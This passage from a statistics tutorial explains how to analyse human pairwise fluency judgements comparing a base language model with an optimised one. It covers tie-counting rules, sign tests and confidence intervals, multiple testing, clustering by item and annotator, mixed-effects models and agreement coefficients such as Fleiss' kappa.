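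The same pooled win rate can describe very different texts. A randomly chosen reader prefers the base model 60% of the time if readers divide 60–40 in its favour on every item, but also if all readers prefer it on 60% of the items and all prefer the optimised model on the other 40%. If a majority of five readers decides each item, the base model wins about 68% of the items in the first case and exactly 60% in the second.

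When every item splits readers 60–40, optimisation has not clearly damaged any particular text, so a developer looking for bad texts would not find any that most people thought obviously bad. The difference may be so slight that readers are nearly guessing, or it may be a matter of taste, such as preferring shorter sentences.

Where readers are unanimous, optimisation has clearly made the writing worse on some prompts and better on others. The developer can read the optimised model's losing texts and look for what they have in common. The model may write worse letters but better summaries, in which case someone who uses it only for letters would find it much worse than they would expect from the overall win rate.

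The table of votes helps to tell these cases apart. If every item divided readers 60–40, five independent annotators would be unanimous on only about 9 items in 100. In the invented study they were unanimous on 34, choosing the base model on 20 and the optimised one on 14. Readers evidently shared a preference on many items, though not always for the same model. This is also why the majority rate was only 57%, rather than the 59% expected if every item had divided readers 55–45. An agreement coefficient measures this shared preference.

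A count of votes per item doesn't show who cast them. Suppose three annotators always prefer the base model's style and two always prefer the optimised model's. Every item then splits 3–2, and the base model wins every majority label. The researchers can detect this consistent split between annotators only if they record which annotator gave each answer.

### Three ways to count ties

Ties create a similar choice. In a second invented study with one judgement on each of 100 items, the base model wins 34, the optimised model wins 22, and the annotator answers "equal" on 44.

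| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 34 / (34 + 22) | 60.7% |
| Split them equally | (34 + 22) / 100, where 22 is half of 44 | 56% |
| Report the net difference | 34 − 22, out of 100 | 12 points |

If a share $t$ of the judgements are ties, splitting them evenly instead of excluding them multiplies the win rate's margin above 50% by $1-t$. Here 10.7 points times 0.56 gives 6 points, and the net difference is twice that, or 12 points. Readers can convert any of these results into the others if they know the share of ties, but many reports omit it.

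Dropping ties is misleading when there are many of them but makes little difference when there are few. If the base model wins three items, loses one and ties 96, its win rate without ties is 75%, even though readers rarely noticed a difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) dropped ties from its human study, where they made up only about 1% of judgements, too few to change a win rate by more than half a percentage point.

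Splitting ties has the opposite fault, because it can make frequent differences and rare ones look the same. A base model with 56 wins and 44 losses gets the same 56% as one with 34 wins, 22 losses and 44 ties. The net difference alone has the same problem. Twelve points could mean 56 wins and 44 losses, or it could mean 12 wins, no losses and 88 ties, in which case optimisation never improved the prose and sometimes harmed it.

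A less careful rule counts a tie as a success. The team could then truthfully report that the optimised model was at least as fluent as the base model on 66% of items, even though the base model scores 78% by the same rule.

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, found that the order of two entries in a translation contest depended on how ties were counted. When ties counted as successes, the system CU-Bojar scored 65.6% and PC-Trans 62.1%. When only outright wins counted, they scored 45.0% and 49.4%. CU-Bojar tied in about a fifth of its comparisons and PC-Trans in about an eighth, so counting ties as successes helped CU-Bojar more. Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties, which puts the two systems almost level, at 56.7% and 56.6%. The contest scored each system against all the others, but in a study with only two models, dropping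 ties and splitting them evenly always put the same model ahead.

### What a tie tells us

Whether to drop or split ties depends partly on why people answer "equal". Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among pairs whose win rates excluding ties were within 10 points of 50%. This suggests that ties are a sign that two models are close, and that dropping them discards information about how small the difference is.

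Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, reached a different conclusion from three sets of data from the same site. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes, and how close two models were in overall rating was almost unrelated to how often they tied. The prompt mattered more, with ties about a third more likely on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer. The two studies report such different tie rates that they may not have counted the same answers as ties. Neither study collected judgements of fluency, but easy prompts should produce more ties in fluency judgements too, since voters have little reason to prefer one model when both answer "Paris".

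If Tang and colleagues are right, researchers can shift a split-tie win rate just by changing the prompts. Suppose the team whose base model had 34 wins, 22 losses and 44 ties adds 100 prompts that call for one-word answers, and the models tie on all of them. Splitting the ties now gives the base model 53% instead of 56%, which halves the apparent loss of fluency. If ties are excluded, its win rate is still 60.7%. This is another reason to settle the prompts and the tie rule in the registered plan.

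Medical statisticians have had the same dispute over trials that compare patients in pairs. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* discusses TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair. The treated patient did better in 11,348 pairs and worse in 7,643, with 11,634 ties, which is close to the split in the 34–22–44 example. The ratio of wins to losses was 1.48, but it fell to 1.28 when half the ties were counted as wins and half as losses. The paper argues that ignoring ties overstates the benefit and that the lower figure is usually preferable.

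Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, prefer to keep the ratio of wins to losses and report the net difference beside it. They think a ratio that splits ties between the two sides lacks insight. Their approach suits fluency judgements because the share of wins with ties excluded shows which model people favour when they notice a difference, while the net difference also reflects how often they notice one.

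### Models that keep ties as an outcome

Each way of handling ties also assumes something about how annotators would have voted without the option of "equal". Dropping ties gives the right forced-choice win rate if the annotators who chose "equal" would have divided 34 to 22, like the rest, while splitting ties evenly gives the right rate if they would have chosen at random.

Some statistical models treat a tie as a third possible outcome instead. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain a version that Davidson proposed in 1970. Each language model has a strength, $s_B$ for the base model and $s_O$ for the optimised one, and one further number, ν, sets how common ties are. In the form given by *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026),

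$$\Pr(\text{base model wins})=\frac{s_B}{s_B+s_O+\nu\sqrt{s_B s_O}}.$$

Replacing the numerator with $s_O$ gives the probability that the optimised model wins, and replacing it with $\nu\sqrt{s_B s_O}$ gives the probability of a tie. In the 34–22–44 example, $s_B$ is 1.55 times $s_O$ and $\nu$ is 1.61. Setting $\nu$ to zero removes ties, and the base model then wins 60.7% of comparisons, the same as when the team drops the tied judgements.

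Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that some judges can't perceive small differences and so express no preference, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. Their model therefore treats a tie as a difference below a threshold. Fitted to the same 100 judgements, it implies that the base model would win 57.5% of forced choices. This falls between the results of splitting ties and dropping them because, in the model, undecided annotators lean slightly towards the base model, but less than the others do.

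The data can't show which statistical model is right here, because both reproduce the three counts exactly. These statistical models are more useful when a study compares several versions of a language model, but even then they can fit badly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single number for ties was not enough to describe comparisons among many chatbots. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than simple rules such as dropping or splitting ties. When a study compares only two language models, the three counts are more informative than either fitted model.

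### Items without a majority

Once annotators can answer "equal", an odd number of them no longer guarantees a majority. Suppose two of five prefer the base model, two answer "equal" and one prefers the optimised model. No answer has the three votes needed for a majority. Under the rule in the Norwegian study, the base model would win this item by two votes to one, but a team that requires a majority would have no label for it.

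Such items can make up a large part of a study. Kale and Roy (2020), in *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, tested a system that turns structured data about restaurants into Czech sentences. For each of 200 examples, three raters used a seven-point scale to compare the system's text with a human-written one. A majority preferred the system's text in 21% of cases, preferred the human text in 9%, and rated the two equal in 40%. The remaining 30% had no majority.

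Among the examples with a winner, the system won 70%. If the examples without a majority count as ties, splitting all the ties gives 56% and the net difference is 12 points. The 34–22–44 example had the same two figures, but dropping its ties gave only 60.7%. The human text would have come out ahead if it had won most of the 30% of examples without a majority.

The seven-point scale probably caused much of the problem. Kale and Roy give a separate percentage for each point, which suggests that two raters had to choose the same point to form a majority. Three raters who found the system's text slightly better, better and much better would then have had no majority, despite agreeing on the winner. Reducing the seven points to "first", "second" and "equal" before counting would avoid this, because three raters would then lack a majority only if each gave a different answer.

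With two annotators, any disagreement leaves an item without a majority. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items, so the rule for split votes decided about half of the expert labels. Jha then counted how often the expert and crowd labels had opposite winners. This happened on 2.5% of items when split votes counted as ties, and on 29.8% when a split vote went to response A if either annotator had chosen A. On the 2,885 items where both pairs were unanimous, so that no rule was needed, the figure was 9.2%.

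Averaging the judgements avoids having to give each pair a single label. *DiRAFT* (2026), which evaluates synthetic financial transcripts, had two annotators judge 100 pairs and kept all 200 judgements. A win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and the win rate is the average. Recording two opposing votes as two ties would not change this average, but it would inflate the number of ties and hide a disagreement. In the five-annotator example, the base model scores 1 twice, ½ twice and 0 once, an average of 0.6.

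This average should be the main result of a fluency study. If the number of annotators varies between items, the team should average within each item first, so that items with more annotators don't get more weight.

Many teams will still want majority labels. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), for instance, takes the majority vote on each item and counts a tie as half a win for each model. Studies that use majority labels should report items without a majority as a separate category. Dropping these items removes many of those on which readers saw little difference. Asking one more person to break the deadlock makes the label depend on a single vote and hides the earlier disagreement.

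### What to publish

The safest course is to publish every vote. The data file should have one row per judgement, with the item, an anonymous annotator number, the side where the base model's text appeared, and the answer. Other researchers can then apply whichever rule they prefer and check whether the result depends on it. They can also find annotators who always favoured one model or one side. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings, partly because its publishers had released only aggregated scores without annotator identities.

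The paper itself can include a shorter table that counts how many items received each combination of votes. Five annotators with three possible answers can produce only 21 combinations, from five votes for the base model to five for the optimised one, so the table fits on a page. Next to it, the paper should give the total numbers of wins, losses and ties, and the win rate under the rule the team chose in advance.

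## The binomial test, and what repeated judgements do to it

If two models write equally fluently, 100 comparisons between them will split exactly 50–50 only about 8% of the time, so one model will usually come out ahead by luck. The binomial test gives the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the models are equally fluent. Many researchers skip this step. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share using any statistical inference, such as a significance test or a confidence interval, fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

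### The exact test

Consider $n$ comparisons in which one person judges each pair and names a winner. Under the null hypothesis, each model has an even chance of winning every comparison. The comparisons are also independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. Every possible sequence of $n$ results then has the same probability, $1/2^n$. The base model wins exactly $k$ times in $\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$ of these sequences, so

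$$\Pr(k \text{ wins})=\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

If the base model wins $w$ comparisons, and $w$ is more than half, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is the sum of these terms from $w$ up to $n$. A split equally lopsided in favour of the optimised model would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value doubles the sum:

$$p=2\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

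For 60 wins in 100, the sum is 0.0284, and doubling it gives the p-value of 0.057 quoted earlier. With five comparisons, even five straight wins give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Statisticians call the binomial test the sign test when they apply it to paired comparisons, because it uses only the direction of each difference.

By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05. The table shows how many wins that takes.

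| Comparisons | Wins needed | Win rate | p-value | p-value with one win fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.041 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 33 | 66% | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 61 | 61% | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 115 | 57.5% | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53.2% | 0.046 | 0.054 |

As a rule of thumb, a model needs slightly more than $n/2+\sqrt{n}$ wins. Because wins come in whole numbers, the test is a little stricter than its nominal 5% level. If two models are equally fluent, a team that requires 61 wins in 100 will wrongly declare a difference in 3.5% of studies.

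The test requires the judgements to be independent, but it doesn't require every prompt to be neutral between the models. If a team draws its prompts at random and collects one judgement on each, the number of wins follows the binomial distribution even though some prompts favour one model and some the other.

The sign test excludes ties. In the earlier example with 34 wins for the base model, 22 losses and 44 ties, it compares 34 with 22 and gives a p-value of about 0.14. Splitting the ties and entering 56 wins in 100 gives 0.27, which is wrong because the binomial formula treats every comparison as a coin toss worth a whole win, whereas the 44 ties each contributed exactly half a win and added no random variation.

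### The interval beside the p-value

A confidence interval should accompany the p-value. The exact 95% interval contains every true win rate that a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level would not reject. For 60 wins in 100, it runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. It includes 50% because the p-value is above 0.05, but it also extends to a preference of more than two to one for the base model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the more common, approximate method. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary from one study to another, is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for an observed win rate $\hat p$, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of $\hat p$. For 60 wins in 100, the interval is 50.4% to 69.6%, which excludes 50% even though the exact test isn't significant. The limits from the two methods differ by less than a percentage point, but that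 can change the conclusion when a result is close to the significance threshold, so a team should choose its method in advance.

A one-sided test counts only one tail. If the team tests only whether the base model is more fluent, 60 wins in 100 give a p-value of 0.028, and 59 wins are enough for significance. A one-sided test is legitimate if the team chose the direction before seeing any votes and would report a large win for the optimised model only as no evidence of a loss. Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false positives. Since most teams would want to report an improvement in fluency, the two-sided test is the better default.

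### Several tests, and several looks

Each extra test increases the chance of getting a significant result by luck. *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020) compared one system with four others on fluency, reasonability and informativeness, which makes twelve tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The same texts were used for all three criteria, so the tests weren't independent and the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

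The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For twelve tests at the 0.05 level, each p-value has to be below 0.0042. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. Ji and colleagues reported all twelve p-values as below 0.005, which limits the chance of any false positive among them to 6%, provided that each p-value is correct.

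No correction for multiple tests is needed when a claim depends on every test succeeding, because each extra test makes the claim harder to establish. The method that Garces Arias and colleagues propose for judging text on several qualities at once works this way. A researcher tests one way of generating text against each of its rivals, and concludes that it is competitive with them only if every test rejects its null hypothesis.

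Corrections for multiple tests protect against false claims of a difference, so they can help a team that would prefer not to find one. If the team adds nine minor criteria, the significance level for fluency falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and a real loss of fluency may no longer be significant. The team should therefore name fluency as the main outcome in its registered plan, test it at the full 5% level, and apply the correction only to the other criteria.

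Checking the votes repeatedly raises the false-positive rate, as testing multiple criteria does. If a team tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as a result is significant, its false-positive rate is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. A team that wants to check early can keep the overall rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold, which for five checks is about 1.6% each time. A team hoping to report no loss may instead be tempted to stop while the sample is still too small to show one.

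### Five hundred votes on one hundred items

In the invented study from the previous section, five annotators each judged the same 100 pairs of texts. The base model won 275 of the 500 votes and 57 of the 100 majority labels. The team can test these results in at least three ways.

| What the team treats as independent | Base model's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
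| 500 votes | 55% | 0.022 | 51% to 59% | 0.028 |
| 100 majority labels | 57% | 0.050 | 47% to 67% | 0.19 |
| 100 item averages | 55% | 0.034 | 48% to 62% | 0.14 |

Only the first analysis finds a significant difference, and it is wrong because it treats the five votes on an item as independent. All five annotators judged the same two texts. If the optimised model happened to write a clumsy sentence for that prompt, they all saw it, so their votes tend to agree. Suppose a team counted each majority label five times. The result would go from 57 in 100 to 285 in 500, and the p-value would fall from 0.19 to 0.002, although the team had learned nothing new.

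Majority labels avoid this error because each item contributes one result, but they don't record the size of each majority. To keep that information, the team can average the votes on each item. The base model's share of the votes on an item is then 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The standard deviation of these 100 shares is 0.343, and dividing it by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a standard error of 0.034. The average share of 0.55 is therefore 1.46 standard errors above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.14 under the normal distribution.

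When a model answers each question several times, Miller likewise recommends averaging the scores within each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the answers would treat repeated answers to the same question as independent.

### The design effect

The cost of repeated judgements follows from a short calculation. Write each vote as 1 for the base model and 0 for the optimised one, and let every vote have variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two votes on the same item. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each item has $m$ votes, which contribute $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the item's average:

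$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

If the votes were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is the amount by which correlation multiplies that variance. It equals 1 if the votes are uncorrelated and $m$ if all the annotators of an item always vote alike, in which case each item gives only as much information as a single vote, as in the photocopying example.

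The team can estimate $\rho$ from how often annotators agree. Five annotators form ten pairs, so 100 items give 1,000 pairs of votes. An item that split 5–0 has ten agreeing pairs, a 4–1 split has six, and a 3–2 split has four. In the invented study, 672 of the 1,000 pairs agreed. Independent votes that favoured the base model 55% of the time would agree with probability $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$. The correlation is the observed excess over this figure as a share of the largest possible excess:

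$$\rho=\frac{0.672-0.505}{1-0.505}\approx 0.34.$$

With two possible answers, this is also Fleiss' kappa, one of the usual measures of annotator agreement.

The design effect is then $1+4\times0.34$, or about 2.35. The 500 votes carry as much information as roughly 213 independent ones. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 0.022 by $\sqrt{2.35}$ gives 0.034, the same as the standard error calculated directly from the item averages.

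The formula also shows that adding annotators has limited benefit. With one vote on each of the 100 items, the standard error would be about 0.050. Five votes per item reduce it to 0.034, but even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.029, because the uncertainty from having only 100 items would remain. Spreading the same 500 votes over 500 items would give 0.022, if the votes were otherwise independent.

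Clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test for language models, has many questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for correlation within passages, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which contains the same mathematical problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

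Lee found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena. Allowing for correlation within prompts changed the standard errors by a median factor of 1.000, and by a factor of less than 1.001 for 99% of model pairs. However, more than 99.9% of the prompts in these comparisons had only one vote for a given pair of models. When $m=1$, the design effect is $1+0\times\rho=1$, however strongly votes on the same prompt are correlated. The result confirms that clustering by prompt can be ignored when prompts don't repeat. It doesn't apply to a study with five annotators per item, and it doesn't test whether votes by the same visitor are correlated.

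The experiment by Ji and colleagues shows how much a published result can depend on the unit of analysis. Five annotators compared 100 pairs of explanations, one by the new system and one by a version of GPT-2 trained for the task. On fluency, the new system won 20%, lost 10% and tied the rest. The description of the sign test doesn't specify whether it counted items or votes. If the percentages refer to majority labels, the test compares 20 items with 10, and the p-value is about 0.10, not below 0.005 as reported. If they refer to votes, the test compares 100 votes with 50, and the p-value is below 0.0001 if every vote is treated as independent. The annotators' agreement on fluency was 0.245, which suggests a design effect of about 2. Correcting for this raises the p-value to roughly 0.003. The result could therefore remain significant after correcting for clustering, but readers can't assess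 it without knowing whether the test counted items or votes.

### Texts as a sample

Treating items as the unit of analysis assumes that the researchers want to generalise beyond their particular texts. If they care only about these 100 pairs, the uncertainty comes only from how other readers would vote on them, not from differences between the pairs. For the invented study, the standard error would be 0.018 and the p-value 0.006, provided that each vote came from an independently chosen reader. The data give strong evidence that readers prefer the base model's text on average over these 100 pairs, but only weak evidence that they would prefer it on average over a new set of 100 pairs.

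Developers nearly always want to know about the next 100. Psychologists who study language faced the same problem half a century ago. An experimenter might compare reactions to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, test the difference across participants, and announce a result about nouns and verbs in general. Clark (1973) objected to this practice in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Clark argued that words and sentences have peculiarities just as people do, so an analysis has to allow for both. The experimenter had treated the words as a fixed effect, as though they were the only words of interest. They should have been a random effect, which *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes as a factor whose levels are sampled from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalise.

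Barr and colleagues give the example of a pet-food company that tests two recipes on seven cats. Each day for 28 days, an expert gives a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, and an ordinary test on the 56 meals gives a p-value of 0.09. Because the meals come from only seven cats, they support a weaker conclusion about cats in general than the same number of meals from more cats would. The repeated meals are still useful because they allow the expert to measure each cat's appetite and remove it from the comparison. Similarly, repeated judgements of the same texts show whether an item's result reflects a preference that readers share or just one reader's whim.

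Clark's article led psychologists to run one test across participants and another across items, and to accept a result when both were significant. This is better than running only one test. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that, in extreme cases, the false-positive rate of either test alone could be at least ten times the intended one. But Barr and colleagues report that requiring both tests still produces too many false positives, increasingly so as effects vary more across people and items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reaches the same conclusion for brain imaging, where researchers show participants a limited set of pictures or words. The problem remains because each test leaves out one source of variation, so passing both isn't equivalent to passing a single test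 that accounts for both sources.

### Annotators as a second source of clustering

An annotator's votes are also correlated across items, since someone who dislikes long sentences will tend to vote against the wordier model each time. Averaging the votes for each item doesn't correct for this when the same five people judge every item, because one annotator's leaning moves all the averages in the same direction and doesn't increase the differences between them. The p-value of 0.14 therefore accounts for variation between texts but not between annotators.

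If every annotator judges every item, the variance of the overall win rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{IA},$$

where $I$ is the number of items, $A$ the number of annotators, $\sigma_I^2$ the variance between items, $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between annotators, and $\sigma_E^2$ whatever variation remains. Adding items reduces the first and last terms but leaves the middle one unchanged.

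Suppose the five annotators in the invented study preferred the base model on 47, 52, 55, 58 and 63 of the 100 items. The standard deviation of these rates is about 6 percentage points. Chance would produce about 4 points even if the annotators had identical tastes. Subtracting the chance variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 4.5 points for real differences between annotators. Including this term in the formula raises the standard error from 0.034 to 0.040 and the p-value to about 0.21, and widens the interval to between 47% and 63%. These figures still slightly understate the uncertainty, because five people are too few to estimate $\sigma_A^2$ well. Judging 10,000 items instead of 100 would still leave a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of annotators.

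Even a small correlation can substantially reduce a study's power, because each annotator usually judges many items. Lee calculated how many judgements a study needs if they all form a single cluster, as they would if one person made them all. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 90% probability takes 1,051 judgements if they are independent and 1,174 if their correlation is 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgements is enough, because one cluster can never be equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent judgements, in this case 1,000.

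Annotators' personal habits can also affect the analysis through ties. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and could answer "neutral". People who often answered "neutral" in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Only ten annotators did both tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9, and neither task concerned fluency. But a sign test discards ties, so if the habit is general, a test on pooled votes will give the most weight to annotators who rarely answer "neutral".

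Earlier judgements can also influence later ones. Garces Arias and colleagues point out that an exceptionally good text may change how an annotator judges the texts that follow. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order prevents this effect from falling on the same items every time, but a person's successive votes may still be correlated.

### Choosing an analysis

For a study with two models and the same number of votes on each item, testing the item averages is the easiest method to carry out and to explain. When the number of votes varies, or when several items come from one source document, a cluster-robust standard error does the same job. Let $y_{ic}$ be vote $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar y$ the overall average and $N$ the total number of votes. The formula that Miller derives is equivalent to

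$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (y_{ic}-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so votes on an item raise the standard error if they lean the same way, whereas their deviations cancel if they disagree. For the invented study, with items as clusters, the standard error is again 0.034. The method needs a fair number of clusters, so it works with 100 items but would be unreliable with five annotators as the clusters.

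Resampling gives a similar answer without a formula for the standard error. A bootstrap draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all five votes on each item together, and calculates the win rate. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when scores are simple averages over many questions, but it is useful for more complicated rules, such as half a point for a tied majority. A program can also test the null hypothesis by swapping the two models' names on a random half of the items, making sure to switch all the votes on an item together. It does this many times and counts how often the win rate is at least as far from 50% as the real one. For the invented study, this gives a p-value of about 0.15.

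Neither method allows for annotators unless the team includes them explicitly. A mixed-effects model handles items and annotators together. For annotator $a$ and item $i$, a suitable version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ia}}{1-p_{ia}}=\mu+u_i+v_a+\beta x_{ia},$$

where $p_{ia}$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the base model's text. The term $u_i$ is the item's own leaning towards one model, and $v_a$ is the annotator's. The model assumes that both vary around zero with variances that it estimates from the data. The variable $x_{ia}$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the base model's text was on the left and $-\tfrac12$ if it was on the right, so $\beta$ measures position bias. Testing whether $\mu$ is zero then tests the difference between the models while allowing for new texts and new readers.

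The estimate of $\mu$ describes a typical item and a typical annotator, not the average win rate. If the base model has a 60% chance of winning on a typical item, and the items' leanings have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, its average win rate is only between 56% and 57%. Papers that use this kind of statistical model should also report the average win rate.

A study that collects separate ratings of the two texts needs a more elaborate statistical model. That model has to let some annotators be stricter than others, and also let the difference between the language models vary between annotators and between items. Barr and colleagues found that omitting this second kind of variation could produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. Pairwise votes avoid part of the difficulty, because each vote already records a difference between the two language models, and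 $u_i$ and $v_a$ describe how that difference varies.

No analysis can make up for having too few annotators. With only five, a mixed-effects model may estimate the variance between them as zero because the sample is small, and then give the same overconfident result as a model that ignores differences between annotators. Such a study can still support a conclusion about how these five people judge new texts, and its report should claim no more than that. To generalise to readers at large, a team would do better to divide the same number of judgements among 30 or 40 people, each judging a different random selection of items.

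## What annotator agreement measures

In the invented study, votes on the same item had a correlation of about 0.34, so 500 votes carried about as much information as 213 independent ones. Researchers usually report this correlation as Fleiss' kappa and present it as evidence that their annotators were reliable. A high kappa means that annotators tended to give the same answers to the same items. It doesn't show that the answers were right or that one model writes better than the other. A low kappa can have several causes, only some of which are faults in the study.

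### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that match. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, gives the formula. If $m$ annotators judge an item and $n_j$ of them give answer $j$, their agreement on that item is

$$P=\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

When five annotators divide 4–1, this is $(4\times3+1\times0)/(5\times4)$, or 0.6. The average over the 100 items of the invented study is 0.672, as before.

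Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$ here. Fleiss' kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, so it is $(0.672-0.505)/(1-0.505)$, or about 0.34, the same as the correlation between votes.

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with it. Here the 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of items, is roughly 0.24 to 0.44, so kappa is quite uncertain even with 500 votes.

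Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of judgements on every item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, which makes it more convenient when some annotators drop out. It starts from how often votes on the same item differ. If $D_o$ is that share and $D_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce, then

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

In the invented study, $D_o$ is 0.328. $D_e$ is 0.496, slightly more than for kappa, because alpha compares each vote only with the other 499. Alpha is therefore 0.339 and kappa 0.337. A third coefficient, Cohen's kappa, applies to two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each of them chooses each answer. James treats it as equivalent to alpha when there are two annotators, but the two coefficients are close only if the annotators choose each answer at about the same rate as each other.

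Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, the answers "base model", "equal" and "optimised model" can be scored 1, 0 and −1, with disagreement measured as the squared difference between scores. Two people who choose opposite models then disagree four times as much as two people when one chooses a model and the other answers "equal". Fleiss' kappa treats both disagreements alike, so a study that allows ties should generally use a weighted coefficient.

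Raw agreement percentages also need to be compared with chance agreement. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of 720 pairs of chatbot responses. The figure rises to 81% if every pair on which at least one annotator had no preference also counts as agreement. But if the annotators had answered at random, using each answer as often as they did in the study, they would have agreed on about 36% of pairs under the strict rule and 68% under the looser one.

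### Agreement and statistical significance

The binomial test considers only the overall split of votes. Kappa measures whether annotators agree on particular items more than chance would produce given that split. The next table compares the invented study with two others, each with five annotators and 100 items.

| Annotators preferring the base model | Invented study | No pattern by item | Each model clearly wins half |
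|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 items | 5 items | 40 items |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| Base model's share of votes | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Raw agreement | 0.672 | 0.506 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| p-value from item averages | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1 |

In the study with no pattern by item, the votes are spread as if each annotator had tossed a coin that favoured the base model 55% of the time, so kappa is almost exactly zero and votes on the same item are effectively independent. A test on all 500 votes is therefore valid as far as the items are concerned, and it gives a p-value of 0.028. This is stronger evidence for a difference between the models than in the original study, even though the annotators agreed less. However, a kappa of zero doesn't rule out correlation between an annotator's votes on different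 items.

When each model clearly wins half of the items, annotators agree nearly perfectly even though neither model is more fluent overall. A team that reported only the high kappa and the 50% win rate might conclude that optimisation had changed nothing, when it had changed the fluency of every text.

### Common answers and the choice of labels

Kappa can also be zero when annotators agree most of the time. Suppose two annotators judge 100 items. Both choose the base model on 81, both choose the optimised model on 1, and they disagree on the other 18. Their raw agreement is 82%. The base model receives 180 of the 200 votes, so the expected agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, and kappa is 0.

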